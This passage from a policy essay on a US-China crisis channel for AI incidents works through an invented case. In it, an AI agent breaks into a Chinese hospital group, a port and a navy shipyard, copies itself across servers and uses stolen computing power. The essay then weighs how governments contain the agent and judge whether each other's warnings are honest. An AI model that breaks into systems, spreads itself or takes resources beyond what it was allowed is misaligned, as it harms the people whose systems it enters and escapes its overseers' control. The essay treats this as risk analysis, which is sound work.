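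Containment requires the sender to share what it knows and the receiver to carry out the work. No Chinese official would let an American company's engineers into a hospital's servers, or run a program they had sent. The company could instead send a short list of readable commands that make the agent quit, which Chinese engineers would test on one disconnected machine. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that governments can design thresholds to identify the incidents that need containment across borders, but that the thresholds work only if it is clear who has which data at each stage. In this case, the company knows how the agent behaves, and the hospital knows which machines it can't switch off.

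Then the two sides exchange findings. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* suggests a summary that includes the nature of the failure, its impact, the containment status and a model card (a developer's short description of a model and its performance). Answering is risky for the receiver because, if Beijing reports which servers it has cleaned, a deceitful sender learns where it still has access. Beijing could confirm the addresses on the sender's list that it had also found and withhold its other discoveries until the intruder was gone.

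Both sides should review the incident a few weeks later, as they would in the dialogue Godek and Elmgren propose. The officials could compare each statement in the messages with what turned out to be true and keep a tally. After a dozen incidents, they would have some evidence to replace the guesses of 80 and 20 per cent. They would still know least about false warnings, because an undetected lie would be counted as an honest report.

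### Forty-eight hours

This invented example continues the case of the agent that breaks into a hospital group and a port. The times are in Beijing.

The damage begins at 19:00 on a January evening. Washington's first notification arrives at 20:40, listing 23 servers, and a duty officer acknowledges it at 20:50. By 21:20 the national computer emergency team and the engineers at the port have the technical signs. An update at 21:40 raises the number to 31. By shortly before midnight, the engineers have found the agent's program on 29 of the 31 servers and on four that were not on the list, two of which belong to a shipyard that builds for the Chinese navy. At 00:10 Washington sends its second message, stating that no part of the US government ordered the activity, and Chinese leaders meet twenty minutes later.

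The leaders may believe the warning because the month has been quiet and the emergency team points out that the agent copies itself between servers, so the company's list was bound to be out of date. In that case, they tell the defenders to block the addresses and isolate the infected machines, and they forbid any action abroad before noon. They use the channel to ask about "servers outside the list", without mentioning a shipyard.

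At 02:30 the company replies that, according to its logs, the agent had been choosing machines by their spare processing power. The shipyard's servers, which run design simulations, are among the most powerful in the province. At 04:00 the company sends commands to stop the agent. The commands work on an isolated server, and by breakfast the engineers have used them nearly everywhere. The cranes start moving at 09:00. In the evening, 24 hours in, the two governments publish short statements with the same basic facts.

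On the second night the agent turns up again on a forgotten server in Chengdu. The defenders remove it and tell US officials, who find it useful to know that the first clean-up missed a copy. By the 48th hour nobody in either government thinks there was an attack. The hospital still doesn't know whether the agent copied patient records, and its lawyers are looking at California law.

**In the scenario where the leaders don't believe the warning**, the messages are identical, but the two navies have been following each other around Taiwan for a week. The leaders think the shipyard is the target and the rest is camouflage, and a general says the Americans left the shipyard off the list on purpose. The defenders block and isolate as before, but they refuse the company's commands and wipe the servers. This stops the agent but destroys some hospital records and most of the evidence.

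At 02:00 China cuts several of its network links to the United States and raises the alert level at its naval bases. American satellites detect the activity at the bases. Washington can't tell whether this is a precaution, and puts its own ships on alert. At 05:00 a Chinese unit breaks into the company's data centre, disables the machines the agent came from, and destroys the logs there, which are the best proof that the incident was an accident. The company still has a second copy elsewhere, and it sent a hash of the logs with its first message.

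The Americans know that China has attacked a leading AI developer. Some of them want to retaliate in kind. Others argue that China will stop there, because it hit only the machines involved. The president waits, and the duty officers keep exchanging hourly messages that mostly repeat the last one. Around the 30th hour, an engineer in Guangdong gets a surviving copy of the agent's program to run on an isolated machine. The engineer finds that it has been using its stolen processing power to work on a materials science problem that the company described in its first update, which a spy would have had little reason to do. China lowers the alert on the second evening without explanation. Neither side apologises, and both cancel the next AI dialogue.

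The second story could easily have ended worse. If two ships had collided on the first night, each government would have had a second apparent attack to explain, and an engineer in Guangdong would have had very little time to find anything.

### Agreeing on the response beforehand

In both versions, officials improvised nearly everything after the acknowledgement. Christopher LaRoche, who cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication, pointed to the lack of agreed steps for this stage and of criteria for sending a warning. According to EconoTimes's summary of the argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the two governments have no common understanding of how to respond to an incident, so a technical failure could look like an attack even with a line in place.

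The lack of an agreed response seems more dangerous than the lack of agreed criteria for sending a warning. Washington could still send a warning if the damage were bad enough, but it could not interpret China's reaction. When China raised its alert level in the example, American officials had nothing to compare it with. If the two governments had agreed that a receiver would normally acknowledge the warning within minutes, isolate its own networks and leave its forces' alert level unchanged, the cut cables would have looked like routine defence and the naval alert would have stood out as something to ask about.

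If Beijing had promised to hold back for six hours after any warning, a hostile Washington could send a false warning and attack during those six hours. The promise should therefore cover only retaliation abroad, never defence at home, and it should lapse if the damage keeps spreading in ways the sender didn't predict. It would also need an exception for nuclear command systems. With these limits the promise would be modest, but in most incidents Beijing would lose little by keeping it.

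In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Lonergan (who co-wrote the 2019 article on cyber escalation under the name Borghard) warns against expecting more than this. The channel Lonergan describes is voluntary and non-binding, with no enforcement or verification. If one side broke a promise about how it would respond, the other could punish it only by believing it less the next time. Anne Sartori argued in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) that this penalty can be enough to keep governments honest, because those caught bluffing find it harder to be believed in later disputes. The penalty works best when both sides expect to need the channel for years.

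Kyle Chan's idea of starting with limited technical exchanges is less ambitious, though Chan warned that distrust between the governments could hinder even those, according to EconoTimes. The idea still has merit because each exchange gives the receiver a claim it can check when little is at stake. If American engineers describe a newly discovered way for agents to escape from test environments, for example, Chinese engineers can try it the same afternoon. The engineers also learn who on the other side knows the subject.

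The main objection comes from Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). An enemy can tell the truth about small matters for years to build trust, then use that trust to make one important lie believable. Ten accurate notes about software flaws should therefore count for little in a crisis over Taiwan. Reports that embarrass the sender would count for much more, such as an American admission that an AI agent had entered a Chinese server, made before anyone in China had noticed.

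The exchanges also depend on who attends them. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting partly on a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the talk drifted to politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each side shares its methods for testing and controlling models without making its own conduct depend on the other's. Engineers could start on that before the diplomats had agreed on a definition of an incident. They would most need to meet the people who would read the logs during an incident, who work for emergency response teams and AI companies and rarely attend summits.
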